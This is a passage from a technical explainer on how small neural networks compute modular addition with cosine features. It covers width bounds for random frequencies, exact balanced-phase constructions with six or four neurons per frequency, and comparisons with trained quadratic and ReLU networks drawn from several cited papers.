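A width proportional to the logarithm of the modulus p is enough, provided that the frequencies are drawn at random. A larger modulus adds more wrong answers that compete with the right one, and it also adds frequencies, but the network does not need a neuron for every frequency.

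Let p be odd, and draw each neuron's frequency uniformly from 0 to p − 1, independently of its phases. Choose an input pair and a wrong answer c, and let D be the amount a neuron adds to the correct answer's logit minus the amount it adds to the logit of c. D averages ½ because the signal term is always ½ at the correct answer and averages 0 over all frequencies at a wrong one. D has variance 35/16 and is never below −2, by the same trigonometry as before.

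The answer c can beat or tie with the right answer only if the N values of D add up to 0 or less, which is N/2 below their average. Bernstein's inequality limits the chance of such a shortfall in a sum of independent terms, given their variance and the furthest that any one of them can fall below its average. Here that distance is 2.5, and the inequality gives

chance that c beats or ties with the right answer ≤ e^(−0.048N)

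There are p² input pairs with p − 1 wrong answers each, so fewer than p³ comparisons could go wrong. The chance that at least one of them does is below p³ · e^(−0.048N). To keep it below a chosen value δ, it is enough to have

N ≥ 20.8 · (3 ln p + ln(1/δ))

For p = 97 and δ = 0.01, the bound requires 382 neurons. A random network of that width has at least a 99% chance of being right on all 9,409 pairs. The bound is conservative, since Swaroop's networks already average 100.00% accuracy at half that width. It grows very slowly with p, reaching 529 neurons for p = 1,009 and 960 for p = 1,000,003.

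With 960 neurons and half a million possible frequencies, hardly any frequency occurs twice. The unwanted terms also cancel across frequencies, so they don't have to cancel among neurons of the same frequency.

Drawing the frequencies at random is essential here. If the 960 neurons had the frequencies 1 to 960, as in Gromov's numbering, even the fastest wave's cosine in the signal term would fall only from 1 at the right answer to 0.99998 at the answers next to it, and the noise would easily hide the difference. The two ways of choosing frequencies perform alike at p = 97 only because the modulus is small.

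### Published bounds

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, also arrive at a logarithm, but they count frequencies instead of neurons. They assume that the unwanted terms have already cancelled, so that the logit of c is a sum of m cosines of a + b − c with random frequencies. Then they ask how large m must be for the right answer to win by more than a fraction δ of its own logit, with a probability of at least ρ. Their condition is

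m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With δ = 0.156 and ρ = ½, this simplifies to m > ln p, or five frequencies for p = 97.

McCracken and colleagues state this as a theorem but call it a heuristic in the appendix. "Heuristic" is more accurate, because the derivation replaces 1 − cos x with x²/2, which is always at least as large, and so overstates the gap between the right answer and the others. A rigorous argument still gives logarithmic growth. Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler relative of Bernstein's, guarantees the same gap with the same probability, but with 13 frequencies instead of five.

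The theorem doesn't give the number of neurons each frequency needs. McCracken and colleagues leave this question open and suggest that it could take a separate paper, because their networks use ReLU. The bound above for handwritten quadratic networks avoids this problem because it applies directly to the number of neurons.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* does count neurons, for ReLU networks with random phases. For a single input pair, it bounds the chance of a wrong answer by

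2p · e^(−NΔ²/72), where Δ = (4/(3π²)) · (1 − cos(2π/p))

The bound holds for any choice of nonzero frequencies when p is an odd prime, so it must cover the worst case, where every neuron has the same frequency. For p = 97, Δ is about 0.00028, and the bound doesn't drop below 1 until the network has 4.7 billion neurons. The required width grows roughly as p⁴ log p. The paper uses the bound only to prove that accuracy becomes perfect in the limit, and it is sufficient for that. The gap between this width and Swaroop's 512 ReLU neurons shows how much the estimate depends on whether the frequencies are varied.

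If the goal is the largest possible margin for weights of limited size, the known results require a width proportional to p. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) describes the maximum-margin network for sums of S numbers when the width is at least 2^(2S−1) · (p − 1)/2. For two numbers this is 4(p − 1), the same condition as in the theorem by Morwani et al. At p = 97 this is 384 neurons, which is close to the 382 needed for accuracy only by coincidence. At p = 1,000,003 it is about four million, compared with 960 for accuracy. The paper adds that its condition may not be the tightest possible.

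Adding more summands increases the required width much more than increasing the modulus does. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* says that the width grows exponentially with the number of summands because the number of unwanted terms does. A neuron that cubes the sum of three cosines has a signal term of ¾ at the right answer, but its contribution there has a standard deviation of 3.8. The ratio is 0.20, compared with 0.49 for two summands, so the network needs about six times as many neurons for the same reliability.

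### Trained networks can manage with fewer

Gromov compared the handwritten weights with trained ones by plotting test accuracy against width. He trained networks on half of the addition table, using either plain gradient descent or AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Both kinds reached full accuracy at a smaller width than the handwritten networks. His explanation is that training can adjust the individual phases so that the unwanted terms cancel better than they would by chance. The curves depend on the amount of data and the length of training (he trained longer with gradient descent), so they don't give a fixed ratio between the numbers of trained and random neurons needed.

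Swaroop's results for ReLU are similar. Trained networks with 192 neurons got more than 99% of unseen pairs right in all three runs, while handwritten cosine networks of that width averaged 92.2%. The shape of the weights explains only a small part of the difference. Trained ReLU weights look more like square waves than cosines, but handwritten networks with square input waves reached only 94.2%.

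The advantage isn't guaranteed, though. Swaroop also trained quadratic networks with 256 neurons on 30% of the table. About 47% of the neurons ended up with input weights near zero, leaving around 136 active. These networks got 99.6% of the unseen pairs right, slightly less than the 99.97% that 128 handwritten neurons achieve with random phases. However, they had to infer the rule from that 30%, while the handwritten network doesn't depend on training data.

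Gromov's explanation also fits an analysis of a related network. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied small ReLU transformers in which both inputs share a phase. They treat the sum over neurons of one frequency as an approximation to an integral over all phases, where each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve. The integral gives the pure signal, a cosine of a + b − c, and the error comes from the finite number of rectangles. Yip and colleagues bound this error using the distances between neighbouring phases. Random phases bunch together in some places and leave wide gaps in others, which wastes neurons. Choosing the phases deliberately can avoid this. With ReLU, a small error generally remains even with well-chosen phases, but with the quadratic activation, balanced phases make the unwanted terms cancel exactly.

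## Can a finite network compute the sum exactly?

A finite network can compute the sum exactly if one chooses the phases instead of drawing them at random. Balanced phases cancel the unwanted terms completely, and about three neurons for each candidate answer are enough. "Exactly" here means that for each input pair, the wrong answers all have equal logits, and the right answer's logit exceeds theirs by an amount that is the same for every pair. Such a network answers every pair correctly, and suitable scaling brings its squared error to 0.

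### The condition on the phases

For a single unwanted term, such as the one in 2a + c, each neuron of a given frequency contributes the same cosine of 2a + c, shifted by its own leftover phase. Adding these shifted cosines works like laying arrows of length 1 end to end, each pointing in the direction of one leftover phase. If the arrows lead back to their starting point, the term is zero for all inputs and all answers, and otherwise the sum is a nonzero cosine of 2a + c.

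With θ as a neuron's leftover phase, the condition is

the sum of e^(iθ) over the neurons of one frequency = 0

Under the phase-sum rule, this must hold for θ = 2α + 2β, 2α, 2β, α − β, 3α + β, α + 3β and α + β. These seven conditions cover eight terms, because the terms in 2a − c and 2b − c have opposite leftover phases, so the same condition cancels both. Phases that meet all seven conditions are balanced.

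Each frequency has to meet the conditions separately. Every unwanted term contains c, so it is a wave over the answers at its neuron's frequency, and waves of different frequencies can't cancel each other at every answer.

### Six neurons per frequency

Number six neurons from j = 0 to j = 5 and give them the phases

α = jπ/3, β = 4jπ/3, γ = 5jπ/3

From one neuron to the next, the first input phase grows by 60 degrees, the second by 240 and the output phase by 300, consistent with the phase-sum rule. Every leftover phase therefore also grows by a fixed step, which the table gives modulo 360 degrees.

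| Term in | Leftover phase | Step per neuron | Directions of the six arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b + c | 2α + 2β | 240° | three, each twice |
| a − b − c | −2β | 240° | three, each twice |
| a − b + c | 2α | 120° | three, each twice |
| 2a − c | α − β | 180° | two, each three times |
| 2b − c | β − α | 180° | two, each three times |
| 2a + c | 3α + β | 60° | six |
| 2b + c | α + 3β | 60° | six |
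| c | α + β | 300° | six |

In every row the arrows are evenly spaced around the circle, so they add up to zero and the term cancels. The signal term has no leftover phase, so its six arrows all point the same way. With the coefficient ½, they give a wave of height 3.

Fewer than six neurons with evenly stepped phases can't do this. With five, for example, every step for β leaves at least one unwanted term with a step of zero.

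There is a simple reason why the six phases work. Neurons 0, 2 and 4 have equal input phases. Neurons 3, 5 and 1 are copies of them, in that order, with the first input phase and the output phase moved by half a turn. Moving a cosine by half a turn reverses its sign, so a neuron and its copy together contribute

w(u + v)² − w(v − u)² = 4uvw

The squares u² and v² are gone, along with the five unwanted terms they produced in 2a − c, 2a + c, 2b − c, 2b + c and c. The product 4uvw still contains terms in a + b + c, a − b − c and a − b + c, which cancel across the three pairs.

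### Twelve neurons for p = 5

With p = 5 there are two nonzero frequencies, so the network has twelve neurons. For the inputs 3 and 4, whose sum is 2 modulo 5, the six neurons of frequency 1 add these amounts to the logits.

| Neuron | α, β, γ | Squared total | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0°, 0°, 0° | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.08 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 60°, 240°, 300° | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.08 | −0.70 | −0.51 |
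| 2 | 120°, 120°, 240° | 2.50 | −1.25 | 1.68 | 2.29 | −0.26 | −2.45 |
| 3 | 180°, 0°, 180° | 1.25 | −1.25 | −0.39 | 1.01 | 1.01 | −0.39 |
| 4 | 240°, 240°, 120° | 1.17 | −0.59 | −1.15 | −0.12 | 1.07 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 300°, 120°, 60° | 0.06 | 0.03 | −0.04 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Sum | | 6 | −2.43 | 0.93 | 3 | 0.93 | −2.43 |

Three of the six neurons lower the right answer's logit, but the six contributions to each logit still sum to exactly three times the cosine of the signal term. The six neurons of frequency 2 add 0.93, −2.43, 3, −2.43 and 0.93 to the five logits, where the right answer gets the 3. For all 25 input pairs, the twelve neurons together give the right answer a logit of 6 and every other answer −3/2.

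For any odd p, a network with six neurons at each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies has 3(p − 1) neurons, or 288 at p = 97. The logit is 3(p − 1)/2 for the right answer and −3/2 for every other answer, which gives 144 and −1.5 at p = 97.

One more neuron removes the offset of −3/2. Its input lists are constant at u = v = ½, so its squared total is always 1, and its output list is constant at w = 3/2. It raises every logit by 3/2, which leaves 3p/2 at the right answer and 0 everywhere else. Reducing the height of the waves to (2/(3p))^(1/3), which is 0.19 for p = 97, and shrinking the constant neuron's output to match gives the one-hot vector itself. The squared error is then 0, apart from rounding error. A random-phase network with 288 neurons, scaled so that its logit for the right answer averages 1, has a squared error of about 1.35.

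### Even moduli

When p is even, the frequency p/2 needs a different weight. For p = 12, this is frequency 6, whose wave alternates between two values. In the full sum over k from 0 to 11, frequencies 1 to 5 each occur twice, once as k and once as 12 − k, but frequency 6 occurs only once, so it needs half their weight.

With halved output lists at frequency 6, the right answer has a logit of 16.5 and every wrong answer has a logit of −1.5. With full weight, the right answer would still have the highest logit, 18, but the wrong answers would no longer tie. Those an even number of places away would have a logit of 0, and those an odd number of places away would have a logit of −3.

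Two neurons are enough for frequency 6. With phases (α, β, γ) of (0°, 0°, 0°) and (0°, 180°, 180°), they contribute 4uvw, which is already a pure signal at this frequency because its four terms coincide. The clock then needs 5 × 6 + 2 = 32 neurons.

### Where the six-neuron solution comes from

*Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets* (Tian, 2024) derives six-neuron solutions, including the two extra neurons for even p, by adding and multiplying sets of neurons. Adding two sets places them side by side in one network. Multiplying them combines each neuron of one set with each neuron of the other by adding their phases, so multiplying a set of three by a set of two gives six neurons.

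This multiplication is useful because the arrow sum of a product is the product of the two arrow sums. If a term cancels in either factor, it cancels in the product. One can therefore look for small sets that each do part of the job:

- Three neurons with α = β = 0°, 120° and 240° cancel every unwanted term except those in 2a − c and 2b − c.
- Two neurons with β = 0° and with α = 0° and 180° cancel those two terms, along with the terms in 2a + c, 2b + c and c.

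Their product is the six-neuron solution above. Tian's formula also covers many others. In the set of two, the second neuron can have any α as long as its β is half a turn from that α. We can also shift all six values of α by one angle and all six values of β by another. Exact solutions of this size therefore form a continuous family.

### Four neurons at most frequencies

A group of four neurons can cancel all but one of the eight unwanted terms. One example from Tian's family has input phases (0°, 0°), (90°, −90°), (0°, −90°) and (90°, 180°), with output phases 0°, 0°, −90° and −90°. The remaining term depends only on c and has a height of 2.8, compared with 2 for the signal.

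This term doesn't depend on the inputs, so a fixed correction to each logit removes it. Tian gets the correction from a single frequency that keeps six neurons. The squared totals of six balanced neurons always add up to 6, as in the table for p = 5, so adding the same list of numbers to all six output lists changes the logits by six times that list for any inputs. The list can contain waves of all the other frequencies, with heights and phases that cancel their terms in c. This mixed solution has 6 neurons at one frequency and 4 at each of the others, which is 2p in total, or 194 at p = 97.

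A constant neuron with a suitable output list could supply the same correction. Four neurons at every frequency plus one constant neuron make 2p − 1 neurons in total, or 193 at p = 97. Both versions depart from Gromov's formulas because some of their output lists are sums of several cosines. The version with six neurons at every frequency does not need such lists.

An exact network with quadratic activations must also have at least 3(p − 1)/2 neurons, or 144 at p = 97. Once the squares have cancelled, each neuron multiplies a number that depends on a by one that depends on b. Adding two angles amounts to multiplying two complex numbers, which takes at least three multiplications of real numbers. A theorem by Alder and Strassen about how many multiplications are needed implies that different frequencies can't share these multiplications. The smallest exact network for p = 97 therefore has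 between 144 and 193 neurons.

### Eight neurons per frequency, and solutions without waves

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, built an exact network a year earlier because their proof about margins needed one in which all wrong answers tie. They started from a school identity. With A, B and C as the angles of a, b and c at one frequency,

cos(A + B − C) = cos A cos B cos C − sin A sin B cos C + sin A cos B sin C + cos A sin B sin C

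Each of the four products takes two neurons, which form a pair like those above and contribute 4uvw. This makes eight neurons per frequency, which gives the theorem's width of 4(p − 1). All the phases are multiples of 90 degrees and obey the phase-sum rule, which is why Morwani and colleagues call their construction a special case of Gromov's scheme. Gromov's formulas leave the input phases free, so they allow both balanced and random phases.

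The sum of cosines gives each wrong answer a logit of −½, not 0 as the paper states, but the proof only requires these logits to be equal. The proof uses the width requirement only to guarantee that an exact network of single-frequency neurons exists. The six-neuron groups provide one, so the theorem already holds with 3(p − 1) or more neurons.

A network can compute the sum exactly without using waves. Morwani and colleagues also describe a network that stores the addition table cell by cell, with two neurons for each input pair and no preference for any frequency. Tian has a version with one neuron per cell. In its simplest form, the neuron for the cell (3, 4) has a single 1 in each list, at position 3 of u, position 4 of v and the position of the right answer in w. When the inputs are 3 and 4, this neuron's total is 2 and it adds 4 to the right logit. The neurons that share only one of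 the two inputs each add 1 to a wrong logit, so every wrong logit ends up at 2.

| Exact solution | Neurons for odd p | At p = 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Four per frequency and a constant neuron | 2p − 1 | 193 |
| Mixed, six at one frequency and four at the others | 2p | 194 |
| Six per frequency | 3(p − 1) | 288 |
| Eight per frequency | 4(p − 1) | 384 |
| One per cell of the table | p² | 9,409 |
| Two per cell of the table | 2p² | 18,818 |

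Some networks store individual cells of the addition table, so zero training error alone doesn't imply generalisation. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) proved that quadratic networks that fit the training pairs perfectly also do well on unseen pairs if their largest weight stays within a limit. Gradient descent with a small penalty on the largest weight can find such networks.

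### How often training finds these solutions

Tian tested whether trained networks contain the constructed groups, using networks with 512 hidden neurons and quadratic activations. There were five runs for each of the moduli 23, 71 and 127. Each network was trained on 90% of the table for 10,000 passes, with a squared-error loss and the Adam optimiser (learning rate 0.01, weight decay 5 × 10⁻⁵). The loss ignored any constant added to all the logits, so the offset of −3/2 didn't count as an error.

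After training, Tian applied the Fourier transform to the weights and kept, for each frequency, the neurons whose wave was taller than a threshold such as 0.05. Nearly all of the resulting groups had four or six neurons. For a group of six, a program tried all 720 orderings to see whether the group was the product of a set of two and a set of three. It then removed shifts common to the whole set, compared these factors with the constructed ones, and counted a match if the difference was below a limit such as 10% of the factor's size.

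About 95% of the groups could be split into factors, with errors of around 0.04 on weights whose overall size was about 1. Of these, about 98% had the predicted structure. The abstract summarises this as around 95% of solutions matching the constructions "exactly", which is generous, since a group can differ noticeably from the construction and still count. The percentage also refers to groups at single frequencies, not whole networks. The test is still demanding, because a group must have the right number of neurons and the right relations among all their phases.

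The share of each type depends on the modulus.

| p | Four neurons | Six neurons, type that can correct the others | Six neurons, other predicted type | No match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 47.1% | 11.3% | 39.8% | 1.8% |
| 71 | 72.6% | 4.0% | 21.1% | 2.3% |
| 127 | 83.0% | 2.3% | 14.1% | 0.7% |

The mixed solution requires one six-neuron group that corrects the four-neuron groups. Multiplying the shares in the third column by the number of frequencies gives 1.2 such groups per network at p = 23 and 1.4 at both larger moduli, which is close to the required number. The shares also imply that only about 55 of the 512 neurons carry a clear wave at p = 23 and about 270 at p = 127, compared with the 46 and 254 that the mixed solution would need.

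Weight decay helps explain why small groups are common. For a given signal, the waves in a group of n neurons need a height proportional to n^(−1/3), so the group's sum of squared weights grows like n^(1/3). This sum is 13% smaller for four neurons than for six. Tian proves a related result: if a large exact solution is the product of a smaller one and another set, a zero-error path connects the two solutions, and the smaller one has smaller weights.

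Not every exact solution turns up in training. For example, Tian's method also produces exact groups of nine neurons by multiplying two sets of three, but these never appeared in the trained networks. In the groups that did appear, the free phases could take any value without affecting the error, but training strongly favoured values that make the group symmetric.

A smaller experiment shows how the number of neurons depends on which terms have to cancel. With p = 7 and 20 hidden neurons, training left exactly six neurons at each of the three frequencies. When Tian removed the part of the loss that penalises the terms in 2a and 2b, training left exactly three per frequency. These neurons have equal input phases, as they would in a network with shared input weights.

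### Shared input weights

With shared input weights, balanced phases can't remove the false peaks at 2a and 2b. If φ is a neuron's input phase and 2φ its output phase, the leftover phases of the unwanted terms reduce to three cases:

- 4φ for the terms in a + b + c, 2a + c and 2b + c
- 2φ or −2φ for the terms in a − b + c, a − b − c and c
- 0 for the terms in 2a − c and 2b − c

A different output phase γ wouldn't help. The terms in 2a − c and 2b − c would have the leftover phase 2φ − γ, as would the signal, and phases that cancelled these terms would therefore cancel the signal too.

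The other six terms cancel if the sums of e^(2iφ) and e^(4iφ) over the neurons of each frequency are both zero. Three neurons with φ = 0°, 120° and 240° achieve this, since doubling or quadrupling these phases gives the same three angles, modulo 360°. Two neurons can't, because if their doubled phases differ by 180°, their quadrupled phases are equal and the second sum isn't zero. The minimum is therefore three neurons per frequency, or 3(p − 1)/2 in total, which is 144 at p = 97.

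He et al. misstate the balance condition as e^(iι · (sum of φ)) = 0 for ι = 2 and ι = 4. This is impossible because such an exponential always has absolute value 1. The condition should be that the sum of e^(iιφ) is zero, which is the form their proof uses.

Their formula for the logits describes what remains. Let n be the number of neurons per frequency, and let h be the output wave's height times the square of the input wave's height. (The paper squares the output height instead, another slip.) With δ(x) equal to 1 if x is a multiple of p and 0 otherwise,

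logit of c = (hn/2) · (−1 + (p/2) · δ(a + b − c) + (p/4) · δ(2a − c) + (p/4) · δ(2b − c))

The true peak is hnp/4 above the background, and each false peak is hnp/8 above it. For p = 5, with three neurons per frequency and waves of height 1, the inputs 3 and 4 produce a logit of 2.25 for the correct answer, 2. The logits are 0.375 at the false peaks, 1 and 3, and −1.5 at the background answers, 0 and 4.

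For odd p, the right answer therefore leads by at least hnp/8 if the inputs differ, and by hnp/2 if they are equal and the three peaks coincide.

He et al. assume an odd prime modulus, and an even modulus would cause errors. On the clock, the inputs 1 and 7 sum to 8, but 2 × 1 and 2 × 7 both equal 2 modulo 12. The two false peaks coincide at 2, where together they are as high as the true peak at 8. Changing the phases or heights doesn't help. For inputs half a clock apart, the two cosines of an odd-frequency neuron cancel, so the neuron outputs 0. Only even frequencies remain, and their waves have the same values at 2 and 8. The correct sum therefore ties with a wrong answer on 12 of the 144 input pairs.

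Classification networks usually turn their logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. For p = 97, with three neurons per frequency and waves of height 1, the lead of hnp/8 is about 36, so softmax gives each false peak a probability of less than 10⁻¹⁵. But the false peaks matter much more under a squared-error loss, where they leave an error of about a third for each pair of different inputs, even with the best scaling and the background removed. Balanced phases and separate input weights would eliminate this error.

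He and colleagues also measured how unbalanced phases affect the loss. They built networks of 128 neurons that used all frequencies but spread the phases evenly over only part of the circle. The table gives the cross-entropy loss, which is close to 0 when the right answer has a probability close to 1. The last column is the length of the average arrow for the doubled phases, which follows from the width of the range and would be 0 for balanced phases.

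| Range of input phases | Loss | Average arrow for 2φ |
|---|---|---|
| 72° | 4.82 | 0.76 |
| 144° | 0.002 | 0.23 |
| 216° | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.16 |
| 288° | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| 360° | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0 |

A range of 288 degrees does worse than one of 216 because the output phase is twice the input phase. Input phases half a turn apart give the same neuron, since squaring removes the change of sign and the output phase moves by a full turn. Half the circle is therefore already balanced, and a wider range upsets the balance until it approaches the full circle. The losses follow the length of the average arrow in all five cases.

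## How close is each trained neuron to a single cosine?

With quadratic activations, trained neurons are usually close to a single cosine plus some noise. With ReLU, one set of experiments found nearly square waves, but another found cosines.

### The training setups

Four sets of experiments supply most of the measurements.

| | Gromov | Doshi and colleagues | He and colleagues | Swaroop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
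| Modulus p | 97 | 97 | 23 | 97 |
| Width N | varied | 500 | 512 | 256 |
| Activation | quadratic | quadratic | ReLU | ReLU |
| Input weights | separate | separate | shared | separate |
| Share of pairs used for training | about half | half | all | 30% |
| Optimiser | gradient descent or AdamW | AdamW | AdamW | AdamW |
| Loss | squared error | squared error | cross-entropy | cross-entropy |

Gromov used no weight decay in the runs with plain gradient descent. Doshi and colleagues trained for 2,000 steps, with a weight decay of 5 in the run relevant here. Swaroop used a weight decay of 1.0, trained from 15 random starting points, and stopped each run when accuracy on unseen pairs had not improved for 50,000 steps, or after 500,000 steps at most.

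He et al. trained on the whole addition table because this made training more stable and the weights easier to interpret. Their main network has no unseen pairs, so it can't show grokking. They studied grokking in a separate run, trained on 75% of the pairs with a weight decay of 2.0.

Morwani and colleagues also trained one quadratic and one ReLU network with p = 71 and 500 hidden neurons, using plain gradient descent for 40,000 steps.

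### The inverse participation ratio

To measure how close a list of weights is to a single wave, Gromov borrowed the inverse participation ratio (IPR) from physics, where it measures how concentrated a wave is in space. The Fourier transform gives the height of the wave at each frequency. Square each height to get that frequency's power, and divide by the total power to get its share. Then

IPR = the sum of the squared shares

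If one frequency has all the power, the IPR is 1. If 48 frequencies share the power equally, the IPR is 48 × (1/48)² = 1/48, or about 0.02. Random weights have an IPR of about twice that, because some frequencies have more power than others by chance.

Published IPR values are hard to compare because they depend on how one divides the power. The usual complex Fourier transform lists k and p − k separately. For real weights the two have equal power, so a pure cosine has two shares of ½ and an IPR of ¼ + ¼ = ½. He and colleagues instead separate each wave into a cosine part and a sine part. A cosine with phase φ then has an IPR of cos⁴φ + sin⁴φ, which is 1 at φ = 0 and ½ at 45 degrees, even though the phase does not affect how periodic the weights are.

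| Division of the power | Pure cosine | Normally distributed noise, p = 97 |
|---|---|---|
| k and p − k together | 1 | 0.040 |
| k and p − k separately | 1/2 | 0.020 |
| Cosine and sine parts separately | 1/2 to 1, average 3/4 | 0.030 |

Doshi and colleagues give the possible range of the IPR as 1/p to 1. But when p is odd and the p coefficients are counted separately, a cosine has an IPR of only ½, and the only real list with an IPR of 1 is a constant. Gromov's formula covers all 2p inputs. Transforming the two input lists separately and combining them in this formula gives a perfect neuron four equal shares and an IPR of ¼. A trained network's IPR is therefore informative only when compared with the IPR of ideal weights under the same convention.

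### Gromov's curve

Gromov made that comparison by plotting the IPR, averaged over all hidden neurons, during training with AdamW, and marking the value for the handwritten weights with a dashed line. The average rises slowly from the start of training and faster around the time of grokking. It keeps rising quickly after the network reaches 100% accuracy on unseen pairs, then levels off below the dashed line.

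Gromov attributes the remaining gap to noise, meaning small amounts of power at other frequencies, and reports that more training and data reduce it. The late rise shows that perfect accuracy doesn't require perfect cosines, since the weights keep getting closer to single cosines after the network has stopped making errors.

An average IPR doesn't show how the noise is distributed across neurons. With k and p − k counted together, an average IPR of 0.81 could mean that every neuron has 90% of its power at one frequency, or that 80% of the neurons are perfect cosines and the other 20% are pure noise. Doshi and colleagues therefore calculated the IPR for each neuron, averaging over its three lists. Their histogram shifts to high values after grokking, so the increase isn't due to a few exceptional neurons. They still describe the periodicity of trained weights as approximate.

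An IPR below 1 also doesn't show whether a neuron is a noisy cosine or a clean wave of another shape. A square wave, which alternates between two levels, is a sum of cosines at odd multiples of its frequency, with amplitudes in the proportions 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on. Its main frequency has 81% of the power, and its IPR is about 2/3, compared with 1 for a cosine.

For quadratic networks, the results of Morwani and colleagues support Gromov's explanation. In their network, the strongest frequency had almost exactly 100% of the power in every neuron's input weights. (They must have counted k and p − k together, since the limit would otherwise be 50%.) So the quadratic activation doesn't prevent training from reaching nearly perfect cosines. But the training conditions were favourable, with a weight penalty that matched the one in their theorem and a learning rate that rose from 0.05 to 51.2 to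 speed up the end of training.

He and colleagues also link the noise to missing data. In their grokking run, each neuron already had a dominant frequency when the network had memorised the training pairs, but other frequencies were still present. They call this a "perturbed Fourier solution" and say that weight decay later removed the extra frequencies.

### Waves with flat tops

Swaroop measured periodicity differently, dividing the height of the tallest wave by the average height over all nonzero frequencies. Random weights score 2 to 3. For p = 97, a pure cosine scores 48 because one of the 48 nonzero frequencies has all the height.

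The ReLU networks averaged 14.4, well above noise but far below 48. This score doesn't determine the shape of the weights either, because different shapes can score about the same. An ideal square wave on 97 points scores about 16, and a cosine with stray waves of 5% of its height at all the other frequencies scores about 14. Swaroop's quadratic networks, whose weights don't form square waves, averaged 14.2 after he excluded neurons with near-zero weights.

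Three other measurements do address the shape. One is the share of a neuron's input weights that lie close to one of two levels. Swaroop set the upper level at the 90th percentile of the neuron's positive weights and the lower level at the 10th percentile of its negative ones, then counted the weights within 10% of either level. This share is 100% for an ideal square wave and about 30% for an ideal cosine.

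| Activation | Average share of weights near the two levels |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 68% |
| Tanh | 43% |
| SiLU | 40% |
| GELU | 38% |
| Quadratic, without near-zero neurons | 27% |

The quadratic networks are close to the value for a cosine, and the ReLU networks are about halfway between a cosine and a square wave. SiLU and GELU are similar to ReLU but smooth, so ReLU's much higher share seems to depend on its sharp corner at 0. These averages come from three runs per activation.

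Swaroop also compared how well square waves and cosines fit each neuron. He took the mean squared distance between the weights and an ideal square wave and subtracted the same distance for a cosine, so a negative result favours the square wave. In all 15 runs, neurons with a clear wave had lower results than neurons without one, with p-values below 10⁻⁵. Swaroop concludes that the neurons with a clear wave fit a square wave better than a cosine. The test doesn't quite establish this, because it compares the two groups with each other rather than with zero. The neurons without a wave averaged 0.033, so the other group's results could be lower and still be positive. The cosine was also at a slight disadvantage, because Swaroop chose the height that best fits a square wave. If the weights were an exact cosine, that height would be about 26% too large.

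A neuron's harmonics, the waves at multiples of its main frequency, show most clearly how close it is to a single cosine. In the widest networks, the third harmonic had about 0.22 times the amplitude of the main wave, and the fifth about 0.07 times. An ideal square wave would have ratios of 0.33 and 0.20. The other harmonics had ratios of 0.04 to 0.06, so the fifth was barely above the background.

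These ratios describe a wave between the two ideals. The table gives its values from its peak to its zero crossing, assuming that the harmonics line up with the main wave as they do in a square wave. The main component of all three waves has amplitude 1.

| Distance from the peak | 0° | 30° | 60° | 75° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 1 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0 |
| With harmonics of 0.22 and 0.07 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0 |
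| Ideal square wave | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | jump |

The middle wave has a nearly flat top and sloping sides. This shape fits Swaroop's plots, where intermediate values appear only near the changes of sign. Although the wave looks "near-square", about 95% of its power is at the main frequency, so by that measure it is nearly a cosine.

### Why the activation affects the shape

A single training step shows part of the reason. Early in training, all answers are still almost equally likely. If a neuron is already an exact cosine and obeys the phase-sum rule at that point, gradient descent changes its weight u(a) in proportion to the output weight for the correct answer times the slope of the activation at u(a) + v(b), averaged over all b.

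As before, let x and y be the angles of the two input cosines, so that the output weight for the correct answer is cos(x + y). The square has the slope 2(cos x + cos y), and the average over y is

average of 2(cos x + cos y) · cos(x + y) = cos x

The change has the same shape as the list itself, so the cosine gets taller and remains a cosine.

ReLU has slope 1 where cos x + cos y is positive and 0 elsewhere. It is positive when y is within 180° − |x| of its peak, and averaging cos(x + y) over that range gives

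change in u(a) ∝ |sin x| · cos x

This is zero at the wave's peak and largest 45 degrees to either side, so the step flattens the wave by raising it around the peak but not at the peak itself.

The ReLU change contains only odd multiples of the neuron's frequency. Its third harmonic is 0.6 times as large as its main component, and its fifth is 0.14 times as large. He et al. give a general result for such a step, in which the component at r times the main frequency shrinks roughly as 1/r². Their printed statement restricts the output weights to odd multiples, which looks like a mix-up of the two layers. In their experiment, the input weights gained the third and fifth harmonics, as in the calculation above, while the output weights gained the second and third.

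One step doesn't determine where training ends, and the third harmonic in Swaroop's trained networks is much smaller than 0.6. Swaroop suggests a different reason for the square waves, which is that they work better with ReLU. In his handwritten ReLU networks, square input waves beat cosines at every width, but only slightly. A handwritten network with cosine inputs would need about 14% more neurons to reach the same signal-to-noise ratio. With the quadratic activation, cosines were clearly better, reaching 95.6% accuracy at 64 neurons, compared with 80.2% for square input waves with cosine output waves.

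*Probability-Signature Dynamics* proves that pure cosines are enough for ReLU networks at large width, so these networks don't need square waves. The remaining question is which of these shapes training produces.

### The conflicting results for ReLU

He et al. also trained with ReLU, but describe the learned weights as cosines. They plotted three neurons alongside the cosines obtained from the Fourier transform, and report that the curves match "almost perfectly". They also report that each of the 512 neurons has a single dominant frequency.

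The difference in wording somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, since a wave with Swaroop's harmonics also has a single dominant frequency. He et al. also found small third and fifth harmonics, which they call "leakage", after training a ReLU network for 30,000 steps from pure single-frequency weights. But a wave with Swaroop's harmonics would fall 15% short of the fitted cosine at its peaks, which should be visible in a plot, so some of the disagreement is probably real.

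The two setups differ in many ways that could matter:

- He and colleagues used the same weights for both inputs, while Swaroop's networks had separate weights.
- They trained on all pairs instead of 30% of them.
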